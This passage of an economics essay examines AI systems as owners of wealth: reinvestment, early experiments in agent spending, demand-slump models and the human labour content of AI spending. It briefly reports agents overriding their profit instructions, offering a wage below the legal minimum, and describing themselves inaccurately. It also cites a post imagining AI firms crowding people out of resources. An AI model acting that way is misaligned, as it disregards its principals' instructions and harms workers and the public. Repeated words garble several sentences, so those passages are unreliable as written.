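The example also requires total output to grow by 8 per cent in the first year and by nearly 14 per cent in the tenth. If output grew by only 3 per cent a year, AI spending could grow at 20 per cent for just under eight years before it took up all output and left people with nothing. The same tendency to reinvest can therefore reduce people's share of output without making them poorer if the economy grows quickly, but make them poorer in absolute terms if it grows slowly.

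Saving would also shift wealth towards the AI owners that saved the most, even if nobody had designed an AI system to hoard. Suppose two AI owners each start with $1 billion and earn 10 per cent a year. One gives half of its returns to people every year and reinvests the rest, while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years the first would have about $11 billion and the second about $117 billion.

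However, this process does not necessarily favour selfish aims. If an AI owner reinvested everything for 50 years to give it all away at the end, its wealth would grow as fast as the hoarder's, and it could then give people far more than the steady donor. But until then people would get nothing, and they would have no way to check whether it really planned to give the money away.

### What AI systems have bought so far

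In the experiments so far, people supplied all the money and usually decided what it was for. Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm came closest to letting AI systems spend freely. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, they offered eleven agents a card with $5 on it to spend on anything they liked. The paper is partly a joke, but the money was real. Seven agents refused, one stalled and three gave the money to charity.

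The refusals don't reveal much about the agents' tastes. One agent replied that it had no personal desires, but another cited a rule against entering card numbers and a third thought the offer was fraudulent. Two of the donations are more informative. A ChatGPT agent with access to a security researcher's stored profile chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, saying it suited the researcher's field. With memory switched off, the same agent chose Médecins Sans Frontières. Nobody had suggested charity, so the idea of giving presumably came from training, but the choice of charity depended partly on the stored profile.

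In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week trading the belongings of 69 employees, and one agent bought itself a present. Its employee had told it to get itself a gift for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which it described as exactly the kind of thing it would want. This is weak evidence that the agent has tastes of its own, because buying a gift was the employee's idea and agents in this market did not always describe themselves accurately. One mentioned having just moved into a new home.

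Telling an agent to haggle aggressively also made no clear difference to prices in that market, while a stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. A weak AI owner might lose money to stronger ones in the same way, whatever it tried to buy.

Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market in San Francisco, had more money and more freedom. Andon Labs, the start-up behind the shop, signed a three-year lease and told Luna to "do whatever it wanted" with the space, Blooloop reported. The result was a boutique much like any other, with "mediocre home decor", according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) mentions a word game and several books about AI among the stock. Books about AI would be sensible stock for a shop famous for its AI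 manager, so they may not reflect an interest of Luna's own.

Luna also hired two full-time employees. Fortune (2026) reported that they formally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. An agent at the company's café advertised for a barista, interviewed the applicants by phone and made an offer. These agents do send money to human workers, but the jobs exist because software can't yet do physical tasks such as restocking shelves, and the decent conditions came from Andon Labs. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent running an office shop tried to hire a member of staff as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The agent gave up when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

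That agent had been told to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy since the first phase of the experiment, but it still gave customers many discounts and free goods. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but the new agent approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused it. Anthropic suspects that both were too generous because it trains its models to be helpful, which would mean that training partly overrode the instructions.

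Four agents described in AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* raised about $2,000 in 30 days for a charity of their choice. Their instructions required them to raise the money for charity, so they decided only which charity would receive it. *Season Recap of the Village* puts the cost of running the agents at about $3,700 a month, so they would have gone broke if they had needed to support themselves.

Instructions therefore explain most of this spending, and training probably explains most of the rest. Developers can evidently produce AI systems that give to charity and are lenient with customers. But sums of $3 or $5 can't show whether an AI owner with a large income and no supervisor would keep these habits.

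Some researchers have studied the preferences of AI systems without giving them any money. In several experiments that Hadfield and Koh review, language models chose much as the consumers in economics textbooks do, with consistent preferences about risk and time. Hadfield and Koh point out that the models learned from those same textbooks, and they cite later work that casts doubt on whether the preferences are stable.

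AI owners would also make mistakes when spending. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested twelve models on purchases for clients and estimated that they wasted between $21 and $71 of every $100. Nine of the twelve fell for a seller's trap at least once. If AI owners shopped this badly, some of their wealth would reach people, but mostly people skilled at cheating them.

### Billionaires and endowments

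Much of this would also be true of a very rich person. Someone with $10 billion who spends $50 million a year on houses, staff and travel consumes half a per cent of the fortune a year. The rest stays invested, and some of the returns pay for guards and lawyers. If an AI system owned the same shares and reinvested the same amount, other people might not notice a difference for years. Korinek lists corporations, non-profits and people who tightly control a powerful company as existing examples of entities that absorb resources and grow.

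Billionaires can consume only so much themselves, but an AI owner can spend each additional dollar on more copies of itself, which need electricity of their own. Billionaires also depend on farmers and doctors and breathe the same air as everyone else, so damage to human welfare affects them at least a little. When they die, their fortunes usually pass to heirs, charities and the tax office.

An endowment is more like an AI owner in that it can last indefinitely. One that earns 8 per cent a year grows a little more than fourfold in 50 years if it pays out 5 per cent of its assets annually, and 47-fold if it pays out nothing. An endowment's enforceable purpose usually stops it from simply accumulating wealth, but an AI owner would have no such purpose unless people gave it one.

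An AI owner's saving and spending in a given year therefore differ mainly in degree from those in these human cases. The difference in kind is that an AI owner's savings might never pay for anything a person wants, while a billionaire's savings eventually do and a scholarship fund's savings pay for students. The nearest human equivalent may be an endowment for the upkeep of a tomb, which pays masons and gardeners for as long as it needs them. If robots could do that work, the endowment would stop paying wages and the tomb would be just as well kept.

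## Whether an economy needs human customers

Many people expect that the owners of machines will have to keep everyone else in money, since otherwise nobody could buy what the machines make. The technology publisher O'Reilly, in an essay on how the gains from AI might circulate, treats the lack of customers as the central limit on replacing workers. Martin Ford, whom the economist Alex Imas quotes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, wrote that an economy built on mass markets must decline under full automation, because its workers and its customers are the same people. The argument goes roughly like this:

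1. Firms need buyers.
2. Most buyers are workers, who pay with their wages.
3. Automation takes those wages away.
4. So firms or governments will have to give people money to spend.

Firms need buyers, but the buyers don't have to be people shopping for themselves. Crane makers, for example, sell to other firms. Workers are a large part of the market today. Economists disagree about whether automation will remove most wages, but suppose it does.

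The conclusion still wouldn't follow. O'Reilly offers Henry Ford as a model because Ford reportedly understood that a mass market needs customers with money, and paid his workers more. But a single firm can't profit this way. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) calculate how much a firm gets back when it shares its profit with its workers. If workers spend half their income on a product that ten firms sell in equal amounts, a firm that gives its workers an extra dollar gets back about five cents in sales. (Ford may have gained in other ways, such as by keeping workers longer.) A government could make every firm pay, but then the argument holds only if owners as a group would lose more without human customers than it costs to keep them.

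People use the argument to defend two claims. The modest one is that spending could slump while income moves from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who save. The much stronger one is that production can't continue without human consumers.

### A slump while income moves to owners

Imas begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When somebody invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers all move to the coconut groves, and cheaper fish may leave them better off. Then somebody invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers now earn nothing, so they can't buy anything. The owners still want only 200 items a day, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand mostly idle.

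The same thing happens less drastically in Imas's model of a whole economy. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents. People also spend a basic amount, C₀, whatever their income. If s is the labour share, output is

Y = C₀ / (1 − m), where m = 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s)

With a labour share of 60 per cent and basic spending of 38, m is 0.62 and output is 100. If AI then cuts prices by 30 per cent and the labour share falls to 5 per cent, basic spending rises only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. But m falls to 0.235, so output falls to about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

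The result depends heavily on how people respond to lower prices. If basic spending had doubled to about 77, output would not have fallen. If it rises only to 40, output falls once the labour share drops by more than three points, to below 57 per cent. Employees' share of US income has fallen by more than that over the past few decades while output has grown, so a drop of this size need not shrink an economy.

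One reason is investment, which the basic model leaves out. In that model, the money owners save disappears from the economy. Normally, interest rates would fall until somebody borrowed the savings to build something. When Imas adds investment to the model, it has to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than 50 per cent to prevent a slump. If interest rates can't fall far enough to bring this about, output drops to about 37. Imas thinks such a rise is unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear. But AI systems that reinvested nearly all their returns could provide this spending themselves. The slump happens only if owners want neither more goods nor more machines, which fits a rich person who already has enough goods better than an AI system that wants more computing power.

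Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy. He expects automation to take time, people to find new things to want, and governments to intervene, but he thinks weak demand could still slow growth.

He also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which an economy shrinks because people save too little. Young workers save part of their wages for old age, which pays for new machines. When software lasts longer, old code competes with the people who write new code. Wages fall, savings fall with them, and the economy can't replace its worn-out machines. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level, while wages fall by 25 per cent. If people save much more, they end up permanently better off. AI owners who reinvested their returns could maintain the stock of machines in this case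 too, but wages wouldn't necessarily recover.

### Ghost GDP

The best-known version of the slump is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which the investment research firm wrote as if it were a memo from June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the stock market has fallen by 38 per cent. Firms have replaced office workers with AI, the workers have cut their spending, and firms with falling sales have bought still more AI to save money. Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake", though it describes the memo as a scenario rather than a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market's dip in the week the memo was published may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

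Citrini calls the result "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Taken literally, this is impossible, because everything counted in GDP has a buyer. (Statisticians treat unsold goods as investment by the firm that holds them.) In one of Citrini's own examples, the money moves from workers to AI suppliers and the firm's owners. A firm that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. If its sales stay the same, workers lose $30 million, AI suppliers gain $15 million and the owners gain the other $15 million.

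According to Citrini, the top tenth of US earners do more than half of all consumer spending, so in its scenario a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. The strong US growth of late 2026 is consistent with the scenario, which has a boom in 2026 and a recession only in 2027.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, summarises a rebuttal by Frank Flight published by Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Flight argues that higher productivity lowers prices, so people can buy more with the same income, and that firms and their owners will reinvest the extra profit, distribute it, spend it or pay it in tax. He also argues that replacing office workers on a huge scale would take far more computing, which would push up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks,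 and this would slow the replacement.

Flight adds that the scenario works only if labour income collapses and owners spend none of their income. That is too strong, because owners in Imas's model spend 20 cents of each extra dollar and output still falls by almost half. A slump requires only that nobody invests the income owners don't spend. Lower prices also do little for people who have lost their wages, and they don't reduce what those people owe on their mortgages. The brake works while computing is scarce, but it weakens as computing gets cheaper.

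Central banks could respond by cutting interest rates. In Citrini's scenario this fails, because cheaper loans won't save the job of a product manager who earns $180,000 when an AI agent does the same work for $200 a month. Lower rates could still raise total spending without saving that job, for instance by making it cheaper to build power stations. A government could also tax or borrow money and pay it to people who had lost their wages. Both are well-known ways to end a shortage of spending, but only the payments would directly replace the lost income.

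An economy can also avoid a slump while its workers gain little. Lichtenberg mentions the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per head grew and firms kept finding enough buyers, even though wages stagnated.

### Firms that automate away each other's customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show why firms might keep automating even if they foresee a slump that would hurt them too. Suppose ten firms each pay workers $100 for a job that AI could do for $30. Workers spend $90 of every $100 they earn on the firms' products, split evenly among the ten firms, and have no other income if they lose their jobs. A firm that automates one job saves $70 and loses only $9 in sales, because its rivals lose the other $81. If all ten firms automate one job each, every firm saves $70 but loses $90 in sales.

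Each firm does better by automating, no matter what the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, since every firm would gain by breaking it. The outcome is somewhat better if some jobs are harder to automate than others. In the paper's illustrative example, seven firms automate 65 per cent of jobs, although their joint profit would be highest at 35 per cent. A monopolist would stop at 35 per cent because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself.

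This model covers a single sector. In its basic version, neither the owners nor the suppliers who receive the $30 for the AI spend anything there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that letting owners spend some of their profit in the sector reduces the excess automation but doesn't eliminate it. But money that leaves one sector can become sales in another. Restaurants may lose customers while chip factories gain them. The model is therefore better at explaining how firms that sell to workers could ruin their own market than how a whole economy could run out of buyers.

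In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) apply a similar idea to a town or region whose law offices, accountants and design studios already use AI. Each firm can keep a team of specialists or let the AI do most of the work. A team costs the same in good years and bad, but clients pay more for its work. Suppose a team costs $40. After paying for AI, a firm keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales if it has a team and 50 cents if it doesn't. If every firm keeps its team, each team spends $30 of its pay locally and each firm sells $110 of services. If every firm automates, that spending disappears and each firm's sales fall to $80.

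| | Profit with a team | Profit without a team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other firms keep their teams | $59 | $55 |
| Other firms automate | $32 | $40 |

The town's firms can all keep their teams or all automate, and either situation can last. Everyone earns more when all the firms keep their teams, but once they have all automated, a firm that rebuilds its team while the others stay automated loses money. The outcome can depend on what firms expect each other to do.

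The two models differ in how hard the problem is to fix. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm always gains by automating, so only a lasting tax on automation would fully correct its behaviour. In the town model, a temporary payment from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams would be enough, because firms would want to keep their teams once most others had them again. Local ownership of the firms doesn't remove the danger, since the fees for AI still leave the region, though the town where the AI supplier's staff and owners live may do very well from them.

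### An economy without consumers

The stronger claim, that production must stop without human consumers, is false as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose several companies own 1,000 machines between them. Each machine builds 0.3 new machines a year, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. After a year there are 300 new machines and 100 scrapped ones, so the stock has grown by 20 per cent to 1,200. The companies sell all the new machines to each other and pay with the money from their own sales. GDP in the first year is 300 machines, all of them investment and none of them consumption, and it grows by 20 per cent a year. After twenty years there are about 38,000 machines.

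Such an economy would never lack customers, though it would eventually run short of materials or energy. It needs machines that can build replacements faster than they wear out. If 10 per cent of the machines wore out each year and each machine built only 0.08 machines a year, the stock would shrink by 2 per cent a year, and more demand from human shoppers couldn't prevent this.

The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky described an economy like this more than a century ago. His work on industrial crises in England appeared in Russian in 1894 and in German in 1901. According to Allisson's *Tugan‑Baranovsky and the West*, John Maynard Keynes later expressed "strong sympathy" with the school of writers Tugan-Baranovsky began. Tugan-Baranovsky rejected the view, which he attributed to Marx among others, that workers' poverty must leave capitalism with goods it can't sell. He started from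 Marx's own tables of how the industries that make machines and materials trade with those that make consumer goods. He argued that when a machine replaces a worker, demand for the worker's food falls but demand for fuel and lubricating oil rises.

Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes Tugan-Baranovsky's most extreme passage. In it, machines replace every worker except one, and the capitalists cut their own consumption to invest more. The economy then produces coal and iron in order to produce more coal and iron, until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky didn't expect growth to be smooth, because firms might, for example, dig too much coal for the amount of iron available and cause a crisis. But he thought crises came from such mismatches between industries and that low consumption alone couldn't cause them.

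His fellow economists were scornful. Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital*, objects that the proof is an exercise on paper, which can continue for as long as the ink lasts. This is a good reason not to treat the tables as a description of real capitalism, but it does little to defend the claim that an economy without consumers is impossible, because one consistent example is enough to refute that claim.

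Luxemburg also quotes Karl Kautsky, who had reviewed the German edition (Gaido and Scattolini, 2019, *Karl Kautsky on Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky*). Kautsky points out that hundreds of firms may contribute to one shirt by supplying cotton, rails or steam engines. A country that specialises in steam engines may seem to produce for production's sake, but its engines still help make shirts for people abroad. So a growing share of machinery in a country's output doesn't by itself show that production has separated from human needs. The same caution applies to data centres, many of which are used to answer people's questions.

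Bukharin thinks it would be economically pointless to produce coal and iron only to make more coal and iron. He argues that real machines have particular uses. More looms sooner or later mean more linen, and if nobody can buy the linen, the looms must stop, and then the factories that make them. Yet he concedes that if coal and iron really were used only to make more coal and iron, there could be no general glut, because too much iron would just mean too little coal.

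That concession settles whether such an economy is possible, and his point about looms explains why the transition could be painful. An economy full of looms and bakeries can't turn into one full of chip factories overnight. *Tugan-Baranowsky and Effective Demand* offers a compatible Keynesian reading of the old theory, in which rising investment can always make up for missing consumer demand. But investment has to keep rising, and somebody has to want to invest.

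### How a human economy could close the loop

Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* imagines how today's economy might drift into such a loop. A company makes car batteries. Its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a parent uses the car to drive a child to football practice. Then software replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, an algorithm replaces the chief executive, and an automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Alexander calls the resulting economy "utterly pointless", even though each step makes business sense.

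Alexander also gives a reason to doubt this would happen. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve some human want. A mining company that accepted only robots as payment and a robot maker that accepted only steel could keep each other in business forever, but nobody would pay to set them up. He therefore thinks such loops would arise only by accident, perhaps because each of a hundred layers of companies served the previous one slightly wrongly. He also expects people to remain the final shareholders.

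A company's customers can change, though. Makers of graphics chips sold them for video games before data centres became large buyers. Alexander's reassurance also depends on all the money ultimately belonging to people. An AI owner that wanted more machines for its own ends would pay for a loop deliberately. Alexander allows for a small version of this, in which a philanthropist endows an automated charity for mathematics. He notes that the charity would influence the economy only in proportion to its money, but that limit would offer little reassurance if AI systems came to own most of the money.

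cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the missing-customer argument more directly. Lions would gladly eat all the food that people gave them, but nobody farms in order to have lions as customers, because lions give little in return. An AI company can both use resources and do useful work, so it can replace people as a buyer as well as a worker. cousin_it thinks the most likely future is one in which such companies compete for territory and growth while people, with nothing valuable to offer, lose access to things like water. The post doesn't establish that this is likely, but the point about lions is sound.

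It also shows what is wrong with the idea that owners must pay for their own customers. Suppose a government takes $100 from owners and gives it to people, who spend it in the owners' shops. The owners get their $100 back, but they have given away the goods, along with the energy and machine time that went into them. In a slump this costs them little, because the machines would have stood idle anyway. If they could have used the same energy and machine time to build more machines, it costs them a lot. (Owners of supermarkets would still gain at the expense of owners of chip factories, so some owners would probably campaign for such payments.)

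Owners' self-interest therefore doesn't guarantee people an income. It gives them some protection while much of the world's capital can only make things for people, since a bakery's owner loses money when its customers do. This protection would weaken if owners replaced worn-out equipment with equipment that served AI buyers. If a tenth of what remained of the old equipment were replaced this way each year, half would be gone in less than seven years.

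The reasons for wanting production without consumers depend on who owns the machines. Human owners could stop expanding at any time and have the machines make food and houses instead, so endless expansion would be a mistake they had reason to correct. An AI owner might want the machines for some later purpose, or might value growth for its own sake. Bukharin's complaint that such production is pointless would not give it a reason to stop.

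The arithmetic also doesn't show that machines can yet do without human workers. A reader of Imas's essay pointed out that somebody has to make the automatic coconut harvester. As long as people mine the ore, build the factory or repair the harvester, some of what owners spend on machines goes to wages.

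## How much human work different buyers pay for

How much of an owner's spending reaches workers depends on what the owner buys. Two centuries ago, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, the economist Ricardo compared two ways for a rich man to spend £10,000 a year. He could buy fine clothes, furniture and carriages, or he could keep many servants, as an ancient baron did. Ricardo thought that keeping servants employed many more people. Producing £10,000 of food and clothing takes about as much work as producing £10,000 of furniture, but the food and clothing then support servants, who also work. He concluded that workers should care how the rich spend their money. He made the same argument about war. A tax that pays soldiers creates jobs, but when peace returns and taxpayers go back to buying wine and furniture, the discharged soldiers compete for work and wages fall.

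John Stuart Mill later turned this into a general thesis, that "demand for commodities is not demand for labour". Mill argued that if someone stops buying velvet and hires bricklayers instead, the bricklayers gain work and the weavers need not lose any, because the velvet maker can use the same capital to employ people at something else. Grieve (2015), in *Debunking Mill's "Fourth Fundamental Proposition on Capital"*, calls the thesis a muddle. Nobody would pay weavers without expecting to sell the velvet, so the buyers ultimately pay them. Mill could overlook this because he assumed that whatever capital produced would find a buyer.

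Grieve is right about the weavers, but part of each argument still holds. As Ricardo saw, the same sum pays for more work in some purchases than in others. A servant can keep all of a £100 wage, while the price of a £100 table also covers timber, rent and the workshop's profit. Mill's argument still applies to what the buyer uses up. An AI owner that pays a musician $100 uses only the musician's time, and the musician can buy $100 of goods. If it spends the $100 on electricity, it uses up fuel and generating capacity that could have served people, and only part of the price goes to workers as wages.

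### Counting wages along the supply chain

A purchase's labour content is the share of its price that ends up as human wages across the whole supply chain. Suppose a bakery sells a dollar's worth of bread. It spends 50 cents on flour, pays its staff 40 cents and keeps 10 cents as profit. If 40 per cent of the price of flour goes to wages for millers, farmhands and truckers, the flour adds another 20 cents of wages, so the labour content of the bread is 60 per cent.

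The sum is harder when industries buy from each other, as power companies and computer makers do. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, a study of why the US labour share changed, handles this with one equation for each good and solves them all together:

θ_i = β_i w_i + (1 − β_i) Σ_j Γ_ij θ_j

Here θ_i is the labour content of good i, and β_i is the fraction of its price left after the producer pays for inputs. Workers get a fraction w_i of what is left, and Γ_ij is the fraction of the producer's input spending that goes to good j.

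Suppose a power company spends 40 cents of each dollar on computers and 15 cents on wages, while a computer maker spends 50 cents on power and 20 cents on wages. The labour content of power is then 0.15 plus 0.4 times that of computers, and the labour content of computers is 0.20 plus 0.5 times that of power. Solving the two equations gives a labour content of about 29 per cent for power and 34 per cent for computers.

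Counting the whole chain also avoids the common mistake of treating outsourcing as a drop in human work. If a car company dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning firm, the car industry pays less in wages, but the same people may be mopping the same floors, and the labour content of a car doesn't change.

Some of the human wages that American spending supports are earned abroad, in places such as Taiwan. In his main figures, Hubmer treats imported goods as if American industries had made them. This barely affects his comparison of households, but it would matter a great deal to a country that wanted to know how much its own workers earn from spending on imported chips.

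### Why richer buyers didn't keep the labour share up

Richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, according to the 2018 draft of Hubmer's paper. A dollar spent by a household at the 90th percentile of income pays 6 to 8 cents more in wages than a dollar spent by one at the 10th percentile. Hubmer calculated the labour content of 362 goods and services from official US tables that show what each industry buys from the others. He then combined these figures with a survey of household spending that began in 1980, and the 2018 draft uses records from 91,894 households.

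Services and manufactured goods have similar labour content on average, so the rich buying more services and fewer manufactured goods would explain little of the pattern. The pattern nearly vanishes if one sorts spending into only those two groups, but it appears within finer categories. It also remains when Hubmer leaves out any one sector, such as housing or health care.

If people spend a larger share of their money on human work as they get richer, economic growth should raise the labour share. Hubmer thinks growth did have this effect, but that cheaper machines had the opposite effect. Until the early 1980s, the price of equipment and software fell by about 3 per cent a year relative to consumer goods. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the labour share was fairly stable. After that, the price fell by about 6 per cent a year, and the labour share dropped by 5.3 percentage points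 between 1982 and 2007.

Cheaper machines reduce the labour share only if firms increase their use of machines enough. Suppose a firm spends $60 on workers and $40 on machines, and the price of machines halves. Its machine bill falls to $30 if it uses one and a half times as many machines, but rises to $50 if it uses two and a half times as many. Hubmer estimates that firms spend more on machines when the price falls. His main evidence is that labour content fell most in goods that depend heavily on equipment.

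Most economists have found the opposite. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, cited by Trammell, found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour in the US. The results may differ partly because Hubmer includes changes anywhere in the supply chain, such as a firm replacing its own bookkeepers with a software subscription, and studies of a single firm or industry can miss these changes. He also considered whether growing market power had reduced workers' share, but rising mark-ups only weakly predicted where labour content fell.

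The finding is discouraging for AI-held wealth. Even buyers whose taste for human work grew with their incomes couldn't keep up labour's share of income once machine prices fell fast enough, and AI systems that own wealth might not have that taste at all.

Buyers' incomes also affect which workers gain. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* attributes 42 per cent of the rise in high-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016, and 210 per cent of the rise in low-skilled workers', to changes in household incomes. The second figure exceeds 100 per cent because other forces pushed those wages down. Richer households bought more from industries that employ many people at the top and bottom of the pay scale and fewer in the middle. A shift from household buyers to AI buyers could change relative wages at least as much, for instance by raising electricians' wages relative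 to waiters'.

### The human work in today's AI spending

The best guide to what an AI owner would pay for is probably the data centre, although people own and use the present ones. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, collected what companies have promised for several sites:

| Site | Investment | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Investment per permanent job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
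| Meta, El Paso | $10 billion | over 4,000 at peak | over 300 | about $33 million |
| Amazon, north-west Louisiana | $18 billion | 2,250 | 750 | $24 million |
| Amazon, Mississippi | $25 billion | no figure | 2,000 | $12.5 million |

A restaurant that costs $1 million to open and employs 20 people needs only $50,000 of investment per job.

A project that creates few permanent jobs can still have a high labour content. Suppose all 4,000 builders in El Paso worked for three years and cost $100,000 a year each. Their pay would come to $1.2 billion, or 12 per cent of the investment, which is a generous estimate because 4,000 is the peak number of builders. The other $8.8 billion would buy chips, cables, concrete and cooling equipment. If 40 per cent of that went to wages along the supply chain, the labour content of the whole project would be 47 per cent.

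Estimates of the wider effect on jobs differ widely. *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026), an analysis by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimates that one mid-sized data centre supports 5,200 jobs. *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs* (Corbett, 2026) reports a much lower estimate from the MIT Center for Real Estate, which studied 1,584 US data centres that opened between 2000 and 2023. The study linked them to about 2.74 additional local jobs per megawatt of capacity. Most of those jobs appeared only after three to five years.

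At that rate, 5,200 jobs would require about 1,900 megawatts, far more than a mid-sized data centre uses and nearly as much as the 2,000 megawatts that Microsoft plans to add in Pecos, Texas. The two estimates probably measure different things. A job that a data centre "supports" may be at a supplier in another state, or may be held by an electrician who would otherwise be wiring houses. The MIT figure measures the change in local employment, which is more relevant to a town but excludes jobs elsewhere, such as those at chip factories. It may also not apply well to the much larger sites of 2026.

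The labour content of chips depends heavily on the seller's profit. Suppose a designer sells a batch of chips for $100, pays its engineers $12, pays a manufacturer $30 and keeps $58. If 40 per cent of the manufacturer's price becomes wages, the labour content of the chips is 24 per cent. If competition forced the designer to sell at cost, the same chips would sell for $42 and their labour content would be 57 per cent, though the same people would be doing the same work. Some of the $58 now goes to human shareholders, but it would go to AI systems if they owned the designer.

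AI developers also buy human work directly. They pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade the answers that models learn from. After any agency fee, nearly all of this money goes to the workers, so its labour content is about as high as that of spending on Ricardo's servants. But once a model has learned a skill, its copies can use it without the developer paying the teacher again, so developers will keep buying this work only while people know things that the models haven't learned.

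The people who build AI might earn very high wages. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI can replace some workers, while others, such as machine learning engineers, are essential for building it. As AI becomes more productive, the builders' wages grow faster than the economy and the replaceable workers' wages fall. If the builders' pay makes up half the cost of AI, each doubling of AI's productivity during the transition quadruples the ratio of the builders' wages to the replaceable workers' wages, regardless of how many workers there are of each kind.

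However, the model leaves out chips, buildings and electricity. In it, people make AI with their labour alone, so under competition every dollar spent on AI becomes somebody's wage. The model can therefore help identify which workers gain, but it can't show how much of an AI owner's spending would reach workers. It also assumes that AI can never replace the people who build it, which looks doubtful now that AI writes most of the leading developers' code.

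### When AI owners do most of the buying

Suppose that 60 per cent of what households spend becomes wages, but only 15 per cent of what AI owners spend. The 15 per cent is lower than the rough figure for El Paso, on the assumption that robots will do more of the building and AI more of the designing. If AI owners do 80 per cent of all spending, the labour share is

0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 15 = 24 per cent

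With AI owners doing none of the spending, it would be 60 per cent. Total wages can still rise if the economy grows enough, and the last column shows how many times larger it must become for workers as a group to earn what they did before:

| AI owners' share of spending | Labour share | Growth needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% | none |
| 50% | 37.5% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 24% | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 17% | 3.5 times |
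| 100% | 15% | 4 times |

An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 31 years to become 2.5 times as large, and one that grows by 10 per cent takes about ten. Growth can easily compensate workers as long as AI owners keep buying some human work, because the economy never has to become more than four times as large. If their purchases contained no human work, it would have to become five times as large when they did 80 per cent of the spending and 20 times as large when they did 95 per cent.

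The spending shares also depend on wages. If AI owners do 80 per cent of the spending, people earn 24 of every 100 units spent as wages but spend only 20, so they must be saving, and their savings will gradually make them owners too. If people owned no capital and spent everything they earned, their share of spending would settle at about 27 per cent. Their wages would then be 60 per cent of their own 27 units of spending plus 15 per cent of the AI owners' 73 units, which adds up to about 27.

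If AI owners bought nothing from people, this support would disappear. For example, workers whose only income came from each other's spending might spend $100 and get $60 back in wages, while the other $40 went to the AI owners of the shops, farms and factories. They would then spend the $60 and get $36 back, and so on towards zero.

These calculations hold labour content fixed, which is reasonable for next year but not for the next thirty years. Hubmer's history shows that the labour content of ordinary goods can fall as machines get cheaper. If it halved for both kinds of buyer, to 30 and 7.5 per cent, the labour share in the example would be 12 per cent, and the economy would have to grow fivefold. Labour content can also rise. People who lost their incomes might grow vegetables and mend each other's roofs, and so keep more of their spending among themselves.

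The average share of spending that goes to workers may also differ from the share they would get of an additional dollar. If chip factories are already running at full capacity, a new order may only raise the price of chips, and the extra money becomes profit. If every electrician already has a job, a new data centre can only hire electricians by paying them more to leave other work. Electricians then earn more, but other people find it harder or more expensive to get a house wired.

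### Whether people would keep paying for the human touch

Some of what people buy will still require human labour if they value certain goods partly because a person provides them. These are called human-intrinsic goods, and a live concert is one example. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, Trammell gives the case that such goods could keep the labour share high, then argues against it.

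The case for begins with a formula for a person's satisfaction:

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods the person consumes, and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so this person could live quite happily without ever hearing a human musician.

But each additional machine-made good adds less than the one before. The next unit is worth 10e^(−K), while the next unit of human service is worth e^(−L). In a competitive market, prices follow these values. If the supply of human services stays at one unit per person while machine-made goods multiply, spending shifts to people:

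| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

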